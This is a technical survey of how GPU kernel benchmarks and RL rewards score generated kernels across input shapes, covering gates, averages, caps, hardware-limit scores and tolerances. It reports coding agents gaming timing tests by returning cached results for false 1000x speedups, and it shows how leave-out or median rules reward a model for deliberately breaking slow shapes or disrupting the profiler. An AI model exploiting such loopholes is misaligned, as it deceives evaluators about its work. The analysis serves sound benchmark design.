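*KernelBenchX* (2026), a benchmark that ran generated kernels on several GPU models, found that 46.6% of the correct ones were slower than PyTorch. The share was 18% on NVIDIA's A100 and 76% on the L20, so a gate that rejects kernels slower than PyTorch would reject far more of them on the L20. These figures are for whole kernels and don't show how the slowdowns were spread over input shapes.

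Automatic kernel optimizers tend to check for overall improvement. *AutoKernel* (2026) keeps an edit only if the kernel is correct and its benchmark result is more than 1% better than the best so far. *KernelOPT* (2026) sets a threshold of 1.03 for replacing a kernel, measured against the current version of the whole model. Either test can accept a kernel that is slower on some shapes if the combined result improves enough. *KernelArc* (2026) suggests the inverse of the geometric mean latency as the score. It requires correct output on every workload but does not limit how slow any one of them may be, so the split kernel would qualify.

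*rl-triton* (2026), a library of kernels for reinforcement learning, has a regression test that requires the speedup on each GPU model to stay above 90% of the lowest value from three earlier runs. The test covers only one shape, with 128 environments and 1024 steps. Speedups vary with shape in the library's own measurements, and the test would miss a regression that affects only other shapes.

A rule can also penalize one bad result too heavily. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-fficiency, a benchmark in which agents speed up real software repositories. SWE-fficiency takes the harmonic mean of an agent's ratios over 498 tasks, after raising any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001. A ratio of 0.001 adds 1000 to the denominator, while a ratio of 1, which matches the human reference, adds 1. An agent that matched the reference on 497 tasks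 and had a ratio near zero on the last would score 498 / 1497, or 0.33.

In the submissions the audit examined, the worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. As an experiment, the audit raised the floor to 0.5, so that a bad task could lose at most one extra unit, about as much as an excellent one could gain. With that floor, the agent in the example would score 0.998. The two floors penalize a single failure very differently, and the audit found that the order of the leaderboard depends on which one is used.

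### Timing noise and strict gates

Strict rules also penalize timing errors as if they were regressions. Suppose a kernel is exactly as fast as the baseline on 20 shapes, and each measured speedup has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3%. The expected minimum is then about 0.94, because at least one of the 20 measurements is likely to come out low. A gate that requires every measured speedup to be at least 0.95 passes this kernel only about 37.5% of the time.

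| Chance that a gate passes the kernel | Gate at 0.95 | Gate at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| True speedup 1.0 on all 20 shapes | 37.5% | 97% |
| True speedup 1.0 on 19 shapes, 0.93 on one | about 10% | about 74% |

Lowering the gate to 0.91 nearly eliminates the false alarms, but it also passes most kernels with a real 7% slowdown on one shape. Adding shapes makes false alarms more common. With 100 shapes and a gate at 0.95, an equally fast kernel passes less than 1% of the time.

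This affects guarded kernels most. A kernel that is 5% faster than the baseline everywhere has enough margin to pass a gate at 0.95 nearly every time. A guarded kernel with one fast shape runs the baseline's code on the other 19, so it passes only 39% of the time. A strict gate on noisy timings therefore discourages the safest form of specialization. The gate could avoid this by exempting shapes on which the kernel demonstrably calls the baseline.

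Averaging nine independent runs also helps, because it cuts the error from 3% to 1%. With a threshold of 0.95, an equally fast kernel then almost always passes, and one with a true speedup of 0.93 on one shape passes about 2% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the runs share, such as a slowdown when the GPU gets hot. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) times the candidate and the reference in the same job where possible, so such errors are more likely to affect both. Where a step in its process requires a performance gain, the gain has to exceed the measurement noise.

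Timing noise alone can cause a set of programs to fail a per-task minimum. In *Accelerate Bench*, the private test timed the unmodified versions of all 32 programs once each. Their speedups should all have been 1, and the median was 0.999, but they ranged from 0.923 to 1.017. Requiring a minimum speedup of 0.95 on every task would have rejected this set. These programs run on CPUs, so timing errors for GPU kernels may be distributed differently.

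A slowdown penalty is much less sensitive to noise. For a shape with a true speedup of 1.0 and 3% noise, the expected log slowdown is about 0.012. At λ = 1, the noise therefore lowers the expected score by the equivalent of 1.2%, regardless of the number of shapes. Ignoring slowdowns of less than, say, 5% could reduce this effect further.

The minimum is also a noisier training reward than the mean. With 20 shapes and 3% noise, the standard deviation of the minimum is about 1.6%, compared with 0.7% for the arithmetic mean. If one kernel is truly 2% faster than another on every shape, the mean ranks them correctly about 98% of the time and the minimum a little over 80%.

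### When users can avoid the slow shapes

If the deployed system can choose the faster of two kernels for each shape, a regression does little harm because the slow code never runs. The split kernel then handles five shapes in 25 microseconds each, and the baseline runs the other five in 100 each. The total is 625 microseconds, compared with 667 for the broad kernel, so a penalty for regressions would have ruled out the faster option.

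Xing and colleagues' dispatcher makes this choice, excluding kernels whose numerical error is too large. It compiles the most frequently chosen kernels before the server starts and the others when a call first needs them, so the first call on an uncommon shape may have to wait for compilation.

The lookup adds 1 to 2 microseconds per call, so ten calls with the split kernel and the dispatcher take 635 to 645 microseconds. This doesn't change the result in the example, but it could if the calls were shorter. With a 1-microsecond lookup, the dispatched split kernel beats the broad one only if the baseline takes more than about 24 microseconds per call, and a 2-microsecond lookup raises that threshold to about 48.

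Maintenance is the larger burden, because someone has to keep both versions correct and repeat the measurements when the GPU, compiler or library changes. In *KernelBenchX*, a kernel's highest speedup across the GPUs was typically 2.15 times its lowest, so a table measured on one GPU is a poor guide to performance on another.

An agent can also build the choice into the kernel itself. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write a fused mixture-of-experts kernel that contains three matrix multiplication routines. On long sequences, the kernel uses the routine based on NVIDIA's CUTLASS library, which is 2 to 7% faster there than the agents' own low-level code. A benchmark that times the finished kernel also counts the time spent choosing a routine.

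When an external dispatcher is available, the score should count every speedup below 1 as 1. *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, does this across tasks by keeping the reference implementation wherever an agent finds no improvement. Applied to shapes, this floor gives the split kernel a harmonic mean of 1.6, which matches its total time of 625 microseconds, excluding lookup time. If the kernel will ship alone, the same floor is a mistake because it gives the narrow kernel the same score as the guarded one, so it doesn't reward the model for writing the guard.

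### False speedups

One falsely high speedup can dominate a score. Suppose a kernel only matches the baseline on nine of ten shapes, but the harness reports a false speedup of 1000 on the tenth. The arithmetic mean is then about 101, the geometric mean 2.0 and the harmonic mean 1.11. Even the geometric mean, often recommended as protection against outliers, ranks this useless kernel above one with a true speedup of 1.5 on every shape.

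In early runs on the mixture-of-experts kernel, Luo and colleagues sometimes saw reported speedups above 1000. These kernels were returning stored results from earlier repetitions of the timing test instead of computing them again, and they still passed the correctness checks. The researchers then told the agents not to reuse results between repetitions or take shortcuts that work only for particular inputs. If a kernel had a legitimate cache, the agents had to report separate times with and without stored results.

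Timing disturbances can also inflate a measured speedup. When *CUDA-L1* measures a speedup above 3, or more than twice the previous maximum, it repeats the test on a different GPU of the same type. This is a sensible check for random disturbances, but it wouldn't expose a kernel that returns stored results, since the kernel would do the same on the second GPU.

### Where to put a cap

A cap, or clip, replaces any speedup above some limit with the limit. It bounds how much a false speedup can raise the overall score, but it doesn't detect the false speedup, which still earns the maximum. With a cap of 4 on each shape, the false result in the example gives an arithmetic mean of 1.30 instead of 101, and the broad kernel wins.

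A cap also limits specialization if it is below the speedup a guarded kernel needs to beat the broad one. Under the arithmetic mean, the threshold calculated earlier was 6 for a fast path covering one shape in ten and 3.5 for two in ten, so a cap of 4 prevents a kernel from winning through one shape but not through two. Under the geometric mean, the thresholds were 58 and 7.6, so a cap of 16 does the same. Both caps have to apply to each shape before averaging.

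In *AMDKernelVault*, the cap of 4 applies to the speed part of the reward, which is worth at most 1.5 points on top of 0.4 for compiling and 1.0 for correctness. The cap is meant to limit the effect of noisy timings and of outliers from compilation and automatic tuning. Typical speedups in training were well below the cap, and changing it made little difference. This suggests that a moderate cap does little harm in ordinary training, but it doesn't show whether the cap prevents narrowly specialized kernels.

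*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* also clips its logarithmic reward at a minimum of −0.5, which corresponds to a speedup of 0.71. A kernel that takes 1.5 times as long as the baseline therefore gets the same reward as one that takes 15 times as long. The baseline is a sequential CPU program, so the upper limit of 16 is easier to reach than it would be against a tuned GPU library.

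Real speedups can also exceed any such cap if the baseline is slow enough. Luo and colleagues measured a kernel that finds the 2048 highest-scoring tokens for attention. Its speedup over a plain PyTorch version ranged from 107x to 5366x across 128 workloads. A cap of 16x would give every workload the same score, so making the kernel faster on any of them would not raise its score.

The largest of these speedups came from a guarded fast path. In 69 of the workloads, no sequence has more than 2048 tokens, so the kernel can select every token without computing any scores, while the PyTorch version does the full calculation. These workloads take about 2 to 4 microseconds each. The other 59 take about 20 microseconds each and account for roughly 84% of the kernel's total time, if the profiled examples are typical. An arithmetic mean of the speedups would mostly reward further work on the first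 group, where there is almost no time left to save. A total-time score or a better baseline would correct this, but a cap wouldn't.

Some training set-ups reward speedup in steps instead of continuously. *CUDA Agent* (2026) gives fixed rewards for reaching performance milestones. When the reward was the plain speedup instead, the trained model wrote correct kernels about as often, but they were substantially less optimized. *CUDA Agent* attributes this to noise in runtime ratios. However, the steps also cap the reward for outliers at the top milestone, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cap from the effect of reducing noise.

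### Scores anchored to the hardware limit

Instead of choosing a cap by hand, a benchmark can use the fastest time the hardware allows. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, do this for kernels on Huawei's Ascend processors. Each operator has 20 public cases with different shapes and data types, and the leaderboard adds hidden ones. For each case they calculate a hardware limit, much like a roofline time, assuming that all the chip's units run at their peak rates and overlap perfectly. If b is the baseline's time, c the candidate's and h the hardware limit, the score for the case is:

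score_i = (b − h) / ((c − h) + (b − h))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. Very slow kernels approach 0. The score for the whole operator, over n cases, is:

operator score = 100 × [0.2 × compiled + (1/n) × sum of correct_i × (0.3 + 0.5 × score_i)]

Here "compiled" and "correct_i" are 1 or 0, so a case with wrong output gets neither fixed credit nor speed credit. A kernel that is correct in every case and matches the baseline's speed scores 75.

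If the hardware limit is 5% of the baseline time on each of ten shapes, the broad kernel gets an operator score of 80.3, the split one 79.9, the guarded one 77.3 and the narrow one 74.7. The narrow kernel is slightly worse than the baseline, as it is on total time in nearly every case where the shapes have equal time shares. The split kernel scores surprisingly close to the broad one.

The split kernel does well because the score is bounded both above and below. On any one shape, speeding up from the baseline to the hardware limit raises the score by as much as slowing down from the baseline to an endless runtime lowers it. A kernel could reach the hardware limit on half of the shapes, be almost infinitely slow on the other half and still score 75. Bounding the penalty keeps one bad shape from dominating the score, as in the audit of SWE-fficiency, but it also means that neglecting a shape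 lowers the score only a little.

The hardware limit also provides a test for false speedups. Gao and colleagues don't cap the score at 1, but they flag any higher score for review because it means that the limit is wrong, the measurement is wrong, or the kernel exploits the test. If the limit is 5% of the baseline time, a false 1000x speedup scores only 1.05. But if the limit is more than half the baseline time, review is essential, because a large enough false speedup makes the score's denominator zero or negative and the score meaningless.

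Measurement noise affects the score more on shapes where the baseline is already close to the hardware limit. If a kernel is as fast as the baseline but its measured time is 3% too high, its score drops from 0.50 to 0.49 when the hardware limit is 5% of the baseline time, and to 0.43 when the limit is 90%.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) uses a similar scale for 235 problems on NVIDIA GPUs. Its score measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the hardware limit a kernel closes. A kernel that scores above 0.5 beats the baseline, one that fails validation gets 0, and the overall result is the arithmetic mean over the problems. The designers' optimization agent had a median score of 0.732.

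These averages can conceal regressions. Chen and colleagues ranked first on a collection of 26 kernels in *SOL-ExecBench*, tested on 660 workloads, with a score of 0.815 and an average speedup of 5.54. Their kernels beat the baseline on 647 workloads, though some of the other 13 may have tied with it rather than regressed. A gate that required a gain on every workload would have rejected between 1 and 13 of the 26 kernels.

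Capping a score at the hardware limit doesn't by itself remove the bias toward fast shapes. The roofline fraction that Yang and colleagues use can't exceed 1 either, but below 1 it rises in proportion to the speedup. If all ten shapes had the same hardware limit, averaging this fraction over them would rank the four kernels exactly as the arithmetic mean does, with the split one first and the broad one last. Gao and colleagues' formula favors broad kernels more because each further increase in speedup adds less to the score.

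### Fraction of time saved

*Accelerate Bench* uses another score that levels off. A correct program earns the fraction of the baseline's runtime that it saves, and a slower or incorrect one earns 0:

reward = max(0, 1 − candidate time / baseline time)

A speedup of 2 gives a reward of 0.5, a speedup of 10 gives 0.9, and a false speedup of 1000 gives 0.999. Without the floor at 0, the average reward would be 1 minus the reciprocal of the harmonic mean speedup, so it would rank kernels the same way as the harmonic mean. The floor changes that ranking considerably when the rule is applied to shapes.

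| Average fraction of time saved | Broad | Split | Narrow | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdowns count as negative | 0.333 | 0.042 | −0.133 | 0.092 |
| Slowdowns count as 0 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

With the floor, the split kernel overtakes the broad one, and the narrow kernel scores the same as the guarded one. The floor makes sense in *Accelerate Bench* because its 32 tasks are separate programs, and a user can keep the original of any program that an agent fails to improve. When one kernel handles many shapes, a user can keep the original for particular shapes only if there is a dispatcher.

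The benchmark also reports a geometric mean speedup, with failures and slowdowns counted as 1. The two scores put its leading agents in opposite order:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean speedup | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| Average time saved | 59.4% | 67.4% |
| Tasks with a speedup of at least 1.25 | 84.4% | 100% |
| Tasks with a speedup of at least 2 | 68.8% | 71.9% |

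Sonnet improved every program by at least a quarter, while Opus had larger gains on some and none on others. Uneven gains affect the two scores differently. For example, an agent with speedups of 16 and 1 on two tasks has a geometric mean of 4 and saves 47% of the time on average, while one with a speedup of 3 on both has a geometric mean of 3 but saves 67%. Each doubling of a task's speedup raises the geometric mean by the same factor, but going from 8 to 16 saves only another 6% of that task's original runtime.

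Part of the reversal comes from three Opus runs that the provider's safety system stopped. The benchmark counts them as failures, so each gets 0 for time saved and a speedup of 1 in the geometric mean. On the other 29 tasks, Opus saved 65.6% of the time, and its geometric mean works out to 4.54. Most of its deficit in time saved therefore comes from the stopped runs. The remaining difference of 1.8 points is close to the 1.5 points a score can change when the benchmark times the same programs again, and it compares Opus's 29 tasks with Sonnet's 32.

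## What should happen to the score when the kernel is wrong on some shapes?

*Accelerate Bench* counts a failed task as zero time saved in one of its scores and as baseline speed in the other. A benchmark that times one kernel on many shapes faces a similar choice whenever the kernel is right on some shapes and wrong on others. Four rules are common:

- The gate: the kernel gets no credit unless it is correct on every shape.
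- The zero rule: each wrong shape counts as a speedup of 0.
- The baseline-speed rule: each wrong shape counts as a speedup of 1, as if the baseline had handled the call.
- The leave-out rule: wrong shapes drop out of the mean.

Suppose a benchmark has ten equally weighted shapes. Kernel P has a speedup of 3 on six of them and gives wrong results on the other four. Kernel Q is correct on all ten, with a speedup of 3 on the same six shapes and 1.1 on the other four.

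| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P, zero rule | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| P, baseline-speed rule | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| P, leave-out rule | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Q, any rule | 2.24 | 2.01 | 1.77 |

Q does everything P does and handles four more shapes, so P should never rank higher. Only the leave-out rule puts P ahead, and it does so under all three means. A model that has written Q could raise its geometric mean from 2.01 to 3.00 by breaking the code for the four slow shapes.

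### When a wrong result pays

Under the leave-out rule, failing a shape raises the mean whenever that shape's speedup is below the mean of the others. The score is therefore highest when the kernel is correct only on its fastest shape. The narrow kernel from the earlier ten-shape example, with a speedup of 12 on one shape and 0.8 on nine, has a geometric mean of 1.05. If it gave wrong results on the nine slow shapes, it would score 12.

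The baseline-speed rule rewards a wrong result on any shape where the correct code would be slower than the baseline. If Q's speedup on its four slow shapes were 0.9 instead of 1.1, its geometric mean would be 1.85, below P's 1.93. Even at 1.1, Q leads by only 4%, a small reward for getting four more shapes right.

Under the zero rule, breaking a working shape never helps by itself, but an arithmetic mean lets high speedups on some shapes outweigh failures on others. P scores 1.80 and beats the broad kernel, which is correct on all ten shapes with a speedup of 1.5. P would also overtake Q if giving up four shapes let the model raise the other six speedups from 3 to more than 3.73. *CANN Bench* also gives wrong cases nothing, but it gives fixed credit for correctness and bounds the speed scores, so P would get 61 points and the broad kernel 80 if the hardware limit is again 5% of the baseline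 time. With a geometric or harmonic mean, one zero makes the whole score zero, so the zero rule acts as a gate that only kernels correct on every shape can pass.

*KernelBenchX* illustrates the leave-out rule across tasks, because it averages speedups over correct kernels only. As GEAK, one of the systems it tested, revised its kernels over several rounds, its share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7% of 176 tasks, but its average speedup fell from 1.58 to 1.44. The kernels it repaired between the first two rounds had an average speedup of 1.16, compared with 1.58 for those that were already correct. Much of the fall therefore came from adding slower, newly correct kernels to the average.

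If failures counted as 0, GEAK's average would have risen from 0.29 to 0.44. If they counted as 1 (baseline speed), it would have risen from 1.106 to 1.135. However, the benchmark's table of overall results lists GEAK's average speedup as 1.15, not 1.44. With that figure, the average would still rise, to 0.35, if failures counted as 0, but it would fall to 1.05 if they counted as 1.

In one task, GEAK's kernel failed to compile in the first round and gave wrong results in the next. In the last round it was correct but ran at only 0.076 times PyTorch's speed. The zero rule rewards this progress slightly, raising the score from 0 to 0.076, while the baseline-speed rule penalizes it, lowering the score from 1 to 0.076. A user who has PyTorch wouldn't run any of the three versions, but a model in training should still learn that the last one is the best.

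### The median over correct shapes

Yang and colleagues use a variant of the leave-out rule in Atrex-Bench. They score each operator by its median roofline fraction over only the shapes on which the kernel passes with all five random seeds, and the score is zero only if there are no such shapes.

Suppose the baseline reaches 20% of the roofline on each of the ten shapes. P reaches 60% on the six shapes it computes correctly, and Q reaches 60% on six shapes and 22% on the other four, so both have a median of 60%. Fixing P's output on its other four shapes would therefore not raise its median.

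Wrong results can even raise the median. If a kernel is correct on all 25 shapes of the main attention operator but reaches 5% of the roofline on 13 and 30% on 12, it scores 0.05. If it fails on two of the slow shapes, those shapes are dropped and the median of the remaining 23 is 0.30. Because this operator has 36.1% of the weight, the two failures would add 0.09 to the agent's total score, and the best agent's total was only 0.107.

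Atrex-Bench also counts a correct result as a failure if it exceeds a time limit. This happened 24 times across the six agents. If the median excludes these shapes, as it does other failures, an extremely slow result can be better for the score than a moderately slow one.

Yang and colleagues publish the correctness rate next to the score, so a reader can see when an agent fails on many shapes, but the ranking doesn't use that rate. GLM-5.1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.015 to 0.012, although GLM-5.1's correctness rate was 46.2% and DeepSeek's was 62.3%. GLM may have written faster kernels for important operators, so this doesn't prove that the median misranked them.

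An operator scores zero when none of its shapes is correct. The stated reasons are that such an operator has no value in production and that dropping it would hide the failure. These reasons seem to apply equally well to a single wrong shape, yet the median is taken over only the correct shapes, so a wrong shape carries no penalty.

They reject the geometric mean for combining operators because of these zeros. Under that mean, Claude Opus 4.7's missing score on the fused mixture-of-experts operator would have made its total zero, regardless of its results on the other 29 operators.

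This is a good argument against combining zeros with a geometric mean, but a benchmark can keep the geometric mean if it counts each failure as a small positive number f instead. P's score is then 3^0.6 × f^0.4, or about 1.93 × f^0.4:

| Value f for each wrong shape | P's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 |

The baseline-speed rule is the case f = 1, and as f shrinks, the score approaches zero, which is what the gate assigns. P ranks below the broad kernel if f is less than 0.53 and below the unmodified baseline if f is less than 0.19. The designer therefore has to decide how slow a correct result must be to count as badly as a wrong one.

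### Requiring every shape to pass

*FastKernels* applies a gate to shapes and the leave-out rule to operators. An operator counts as correct only if the kernel passes every benchmarked case, and the combined speedup is the geometric mean over only the correct operators. P would fail, so a model can't raise its score by failing individual shapes, though it can still do so by failing every shape of a slow operator.

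This effect can be large. *FastKernels* tested the coding agent Codex on 21 large building blocks of neural networks, such as whole transformer layers. When tested separately, 19 of its kernels were correct, with a geometric mean speedup of 2.92. Of these, 18 were at least as fast as the production kernels. The benchmark then ran those 18 together with Codex's own kernels for the smaller operations inside them. Only 5 still gave correct results, but the geometric mean rose to 5.79.

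Those five kernels were only 4% faster than before, so most of the rise came from slower kernels dropping out of the mean. If every missing block counted at baseline speed, Codex's score would fall from 2.64 to 1.52.

For whole models, *FastKernels* adds a penalty for failures by multiplying three numbers:

score = speedup over working models × average correctness × share of models that work

Each number is an average over families of models. The agent KDA scored 1.13 × 0.98 × 1.00, or 1.11. Claude Code had almost the same speedup but scored 1.09 × 0.61 × 0.52, or 0.35, because its kernels broke more models.

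A simpler version for shapes could multiply the geometric mean speedup over the correct shapes by the fraction of shapes that are correct. P would then score 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, below Q's 2.01. Failing a shape can still raise the score, but only if a correct result would be much slower on that shape than on the others. Suppose a kernel is correct on nine of ten shapes, with a geometric mean speedup of g, and a correct result on the tenth would have a speedup of s. The score is g^0.9 × s^0.1 if the tenth is correct and 0.9 × g if it is wrong. The wrong result scores higher only if s is less than 0.9^10 × g, or about 35% of g.

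Multiplying by the share of working models can also favor kernels that save no time. A set from Dr. Kernel, a model trained to write kernels, slowed the models it worked in by about 2% but scored 0.63. A set from the agent AKO sped up the models it worked in by 15% but scored 0.42, because it worked in fewer of them. A user who must use a whole set might prefer Dr. Kernel's, but a user who can keep the production kernels wherever a set fails would do better with AKO's.

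Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) also use a gate in *Astra*, a system in which several language-model agents test, profile and rewrite existing kernels. A rewritten kernel is correct only if its largest error over all test inputs is within the tolerance, so accurate results on some shapes can't compensate for a wrong one. Its score is the geometric mean speedup over those inputs. They also check the final kernels with tests they wrote themselves rather than relying on the agents' tests.

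Zhou and colleagues' system times a kernel only after it has passed every correctness case. The score is averaged over "shapes with valid measurements", but this differs from the leave-out rule because a shape can be missing from the mean only if the profiler failed to measure it. The system retries a failed measurement up to three times. P is never timed, so its wrong results can't raise its score.

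A small loophole remains, because a kernel that passes every correctness case but repeatedly disrupts the profiler on its slow shapes would get a higher mean. Giving no speed bonus when any measurement is missing would close the loophole, but a kernel could then lose its bonus because of a profiler fault.

### Partial credit in training

A correctness gate suits a contest, but it can leave a weak model with nothing to learn from. If every kernel in a GRPO group fails the gate, they all score zero, so the group provides no differences in score to train on. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about groups in which most attempts fail.

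When correct kernels are rare, a group of attempts often contains none. If each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of passing every shape, a group of 16 contains no correct kernel about 85% of the time. At a 20% chance, that falls to about 3%.

The reward that Zhou and colleagues use avoids the problem by giving credit for each case passed. Its full formula is:

reward = 0.02 × valid + 0.15 × compiled + 0.60 × fraction passed + 0.13 × all passed + 0.40 × min(speedup / 2, 1)

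Here "valid", "compiled" and "all passed" are 1 or 0, and "valid" means the code passes an initial check that doesn't run it. The speed term is zero unless all cases pass. Suppose four kernels compile and pass 0, 3, 6 and 9 of ten cases. A gate gives all four zero. With partial credit they earn 0.17, 0.35, 0.53 and 0.71, which GRPO normalizes to about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. These differences let the model learn which kernels are closer to being correct.

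P earns 0.53 from this reward and Q earns 1.30, the maximum. No wrong kernel can outrank a correct one, because a kernel that fails one case out of many earns less than 0.77, while one that passes them all earns at least 0.90 even if it is extremely slow. According to the paper's text, a correct kernel with no speedup earns 0.90, but under the formula, a correct kernel that runs exactly at baseline speed earns 1.10.

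Partial credit can also discourage risky rewrites. Suppose a model's kernels reliably pass six of ten cases and earn 0.53. The model could try a rewrite that either passes all ten at baseline speed, for 1.10, or compiles but passes none, for 0.17. The rewrite raises the expected reward only if it succeeds more than 39% of the time. Without credit for partial passes, any chance of success would make the rewrite worthwhile. A larger bonus for passing every case would lower the 39% threshold.

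Zhou and colleagues also reward progress within a long attempt. They divide the attempt into segments, and half of each segment's reward depends on how much the score changed during it. Fixing two of ten cases adds 0.12 to the score, while breaking a working kernel lowers it. On 95 operator tasks for Ascend processors, a model trained this way wrote correct kernels for 68, compared with 29 for one trained with ordinary GRPO. Its kernels beat PyTorch on 28 tasks, compared with 8 for the GRPO model.

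The results were less clear on KernelBench's simplest level, where training with segments raised the number of correct kernels from 66 to 73 out of 100 but lowered the number faster than PyTorch from 26 to 23. Ordinary GRPO presumably used the same final reward, including credit for partial passes. If so, these comparisons show the value of giving credit earlier in an attempt, but they don't test partial credit against a gate.

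Better feedback can help without any change in the reward. After each test, the agent in this system gets a report that lists how many cases passed and groups the errors by type. Adding the full set of tools, including these reports and a library of programming guidance, raised the number of correct kernels from an untrained model on KernelBench's second level from 7 to 34 out of 100, but on the third level the number fell from 4 to 2 out of 50.

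Another option is to normalize correctness and speed separately within each group, and to compare speed only among kernels that pass every shape. An unusually high speedup then can't shrink the reward difference between a kernel that passes six shapes and one that passes nine. The designer still has to choose how much weight to give each part, and speed can't be compared in a group with only one correct kernel.

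A training program could also keep the gate but add shapes gradually. If a model has an independent 70% chance of being right on each shape, it passes two shapes 49% of the time but ten shapes only 2.8% of the time. Starting with two would give it more correct kernels to learn from. This is a suggestion, not a measured result. If the first shapes are all multiples of the tile size, the model may learn code that works only for such sizes, so at least one early shape should have a dimension that isn't a multiple.

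### A tolerance can reject a good kernel

A gate also makes the score sensitive to how the test defines a correct result. Adding the same numbers in different ways on a GPU gives slightly different rounding errors, so the test has to allow some deviation. Suppose a sound kernel has a 1% chance of exceeding the tolerance in each check, independently of the others. With ten shapes and five random seeds per shape, it passes all 50 checks only about 60% of the time. On average, it passes all five checks for about 95% of the shapes, so partial credit would barely penalize it.

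There is no agreed tolerance. Zhou and colleagues think a common tolerance of 0.01 for both absolute and relative error is too lenient because it passes some incorrect kernels. They use much tighter limits for 32-bit numbers and require every output element to meet them. *FastKernels* instead passes a result in its single-operator tests if at least 99% of the elements are within tolerance.

The 99% rule keeps a few rounding errors from ruining a kernel's score, but it can hide mistakes at the edges of an output. A kernel that gets the entire last row of a 4096 by 4096 matrix wrong still passes, because only 0.02% of the elements are affected. The same mistake fails the test if the matrix has fewer than 100 rows, so small test shapes are important even if they account for little runtime.

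A benchmark can set its tolerance by comparing two runs of the reference. In its tests of whole models, *FastKernels* runs the production code a second time after a fresh compilation and measures how much the outputs differ. Kernels with deviations up to the 95th percentile of this difference get full correctness credit. Beyond that, the credit falls steadily to zero at a deviation of 0.5. A model with an average credit below 0.9 counts as broken.

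*FastKernels* halved and doubled both tolerance limits to see how much they affected the ranking. The top four of ten entries kept their places, but the order below them changed. One of Codex's two entries ranked ninth with the halved limits, sixth with the original ones and fifth with the doubled ones.

### Refusing a shape is better than getting it wrong

A kernel can also leave shapes it can't handle to the baseline, either by reporting an error that makes the calling program use the baseline or by calling the baseline itself. If P did this for its four bad shapes, every answer would be correct. With a baseline time of 100 microseconds per shape, the ten calls would take 600 microseconds plus the short time needed to check each shape. Ignoring the checks, P's total-time speedup would be 1.67, the same as its harmonic mean under the baseline-speed rule.

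That rule is therefore reasonable for explicit refusals but not for silent errors. A user can't replace a wrong result without knowing it is wrong. Comparing every output with the baseline's would reveal the errors, but running the baseline every time would cancel any time the faster kernel saved.

Silent errors are common. Yang and colleagues classified 683 failures on individual shapes across their six agents. In 257 (38%), the kernel ran and returned an output of the right size and type but with wrong numbers. In the other 426, it didn't compile, reported an error or exceeded a time limit. A calling program could in principle detect those failures and switch to the baseline, although waiting for a time limit could be slow.

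Scoring refused shapes at baseline speed is less appropriate when a benchmark is meant to measure how well a model writes kernels, because the model can get correct results by calling existing code. In Atrex-Bench, Kimi-K2.6 was fully correct on 23 of the 30 operators, but code in the required kernel language accounted for more than half of the runtime on only 10 operators. Yang and colleagues report this share of runtime separately from correctness. *FastKernels* accepts an unchanged production kernel as correct with a speedup of 1 but doesn't count it as faster than production.

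Zhou and colleagues go further and reject any submission that leaves part of the main computation to PyTorch. This prevents a model from getting credit for correctness without writing a complete kernel. The rule also forbids writing a fast path for some shapes and handing unusual ones to PyTorch, so the model has to write the general version too. In deployment, this restriction would be a mistake whenever PyTorch's version is faster than the model's.

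None of these rules can penalize an error on a shape that nobody tests. Wei and colleagues point out that a finite set of tests stands in for correctness on all inputs, which can't be established in practice. When *FastKernels* put kernels that had passed its gate into whole models, many had to be removed. Of the 245 removals with an identified cause, 127 were for crashes on shapes that the running models produced. A guard that accepts only tested shapes would send those calls to the baseline.

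## How do kernels tuned on a fixed set of shapes perform on other shapes?

A kernel tuned on a fixed set of shapes can crash on other shapes, or it can give the right answer but lose its speed advantage. A crash is easier to notice, but neither problem shows up in a score that covers only the tuned shapes. Four research groups have tuned kernels on some shapes and measured them on others.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the robust-kbench benchmark and used language models to evolve kernels for common neural network operations. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran a coding agent for seven days to improve attention kernels. *ForgeStencil* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) covered stencils, which repeatedly update each grid point from its neighbors and are common in weather and fluid simulations.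 *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents on 196 kernel tasks for AMD GPUs.

| | Shapes used in tuning | Other shapes | Rule during tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues | One for speed, several for correctness | New input sizes | Runtime on the one shape |
| *AVO* | Eight attention configurations | 72 further configurations | Geometric mean of throughput |
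| *ForgeStencil* | Mainly cubic grids | Long slabs and thin rectangular grids | A gain on one case, with no loss above 2% on any other |
| Younesian and colleagues | Several per task | Odd sizes, tensors with more dimensions | Arithmetic mean of speedups, if correct on all |

### Tuning for speed on one shape

Lange and colleagues timed each kernel on a single configuration, so its speed on other shapes did not affect whether it was selected. On new shapes, the kernels for layer normalization and a linear layer followed by ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) lost performance, but those for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept their advantage.

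Lange and colleagues suggest that the kernels for the simpler operations relied on patterns specific to the tuned size. That is plausible, but three operations are too few to show that kernels for more complex operations generalize better to other sizes. A kernel for a block of several operations can also save time at any size, for example by not writing intermediate results to memory, and the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

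### Attention kernels on 80 configurations

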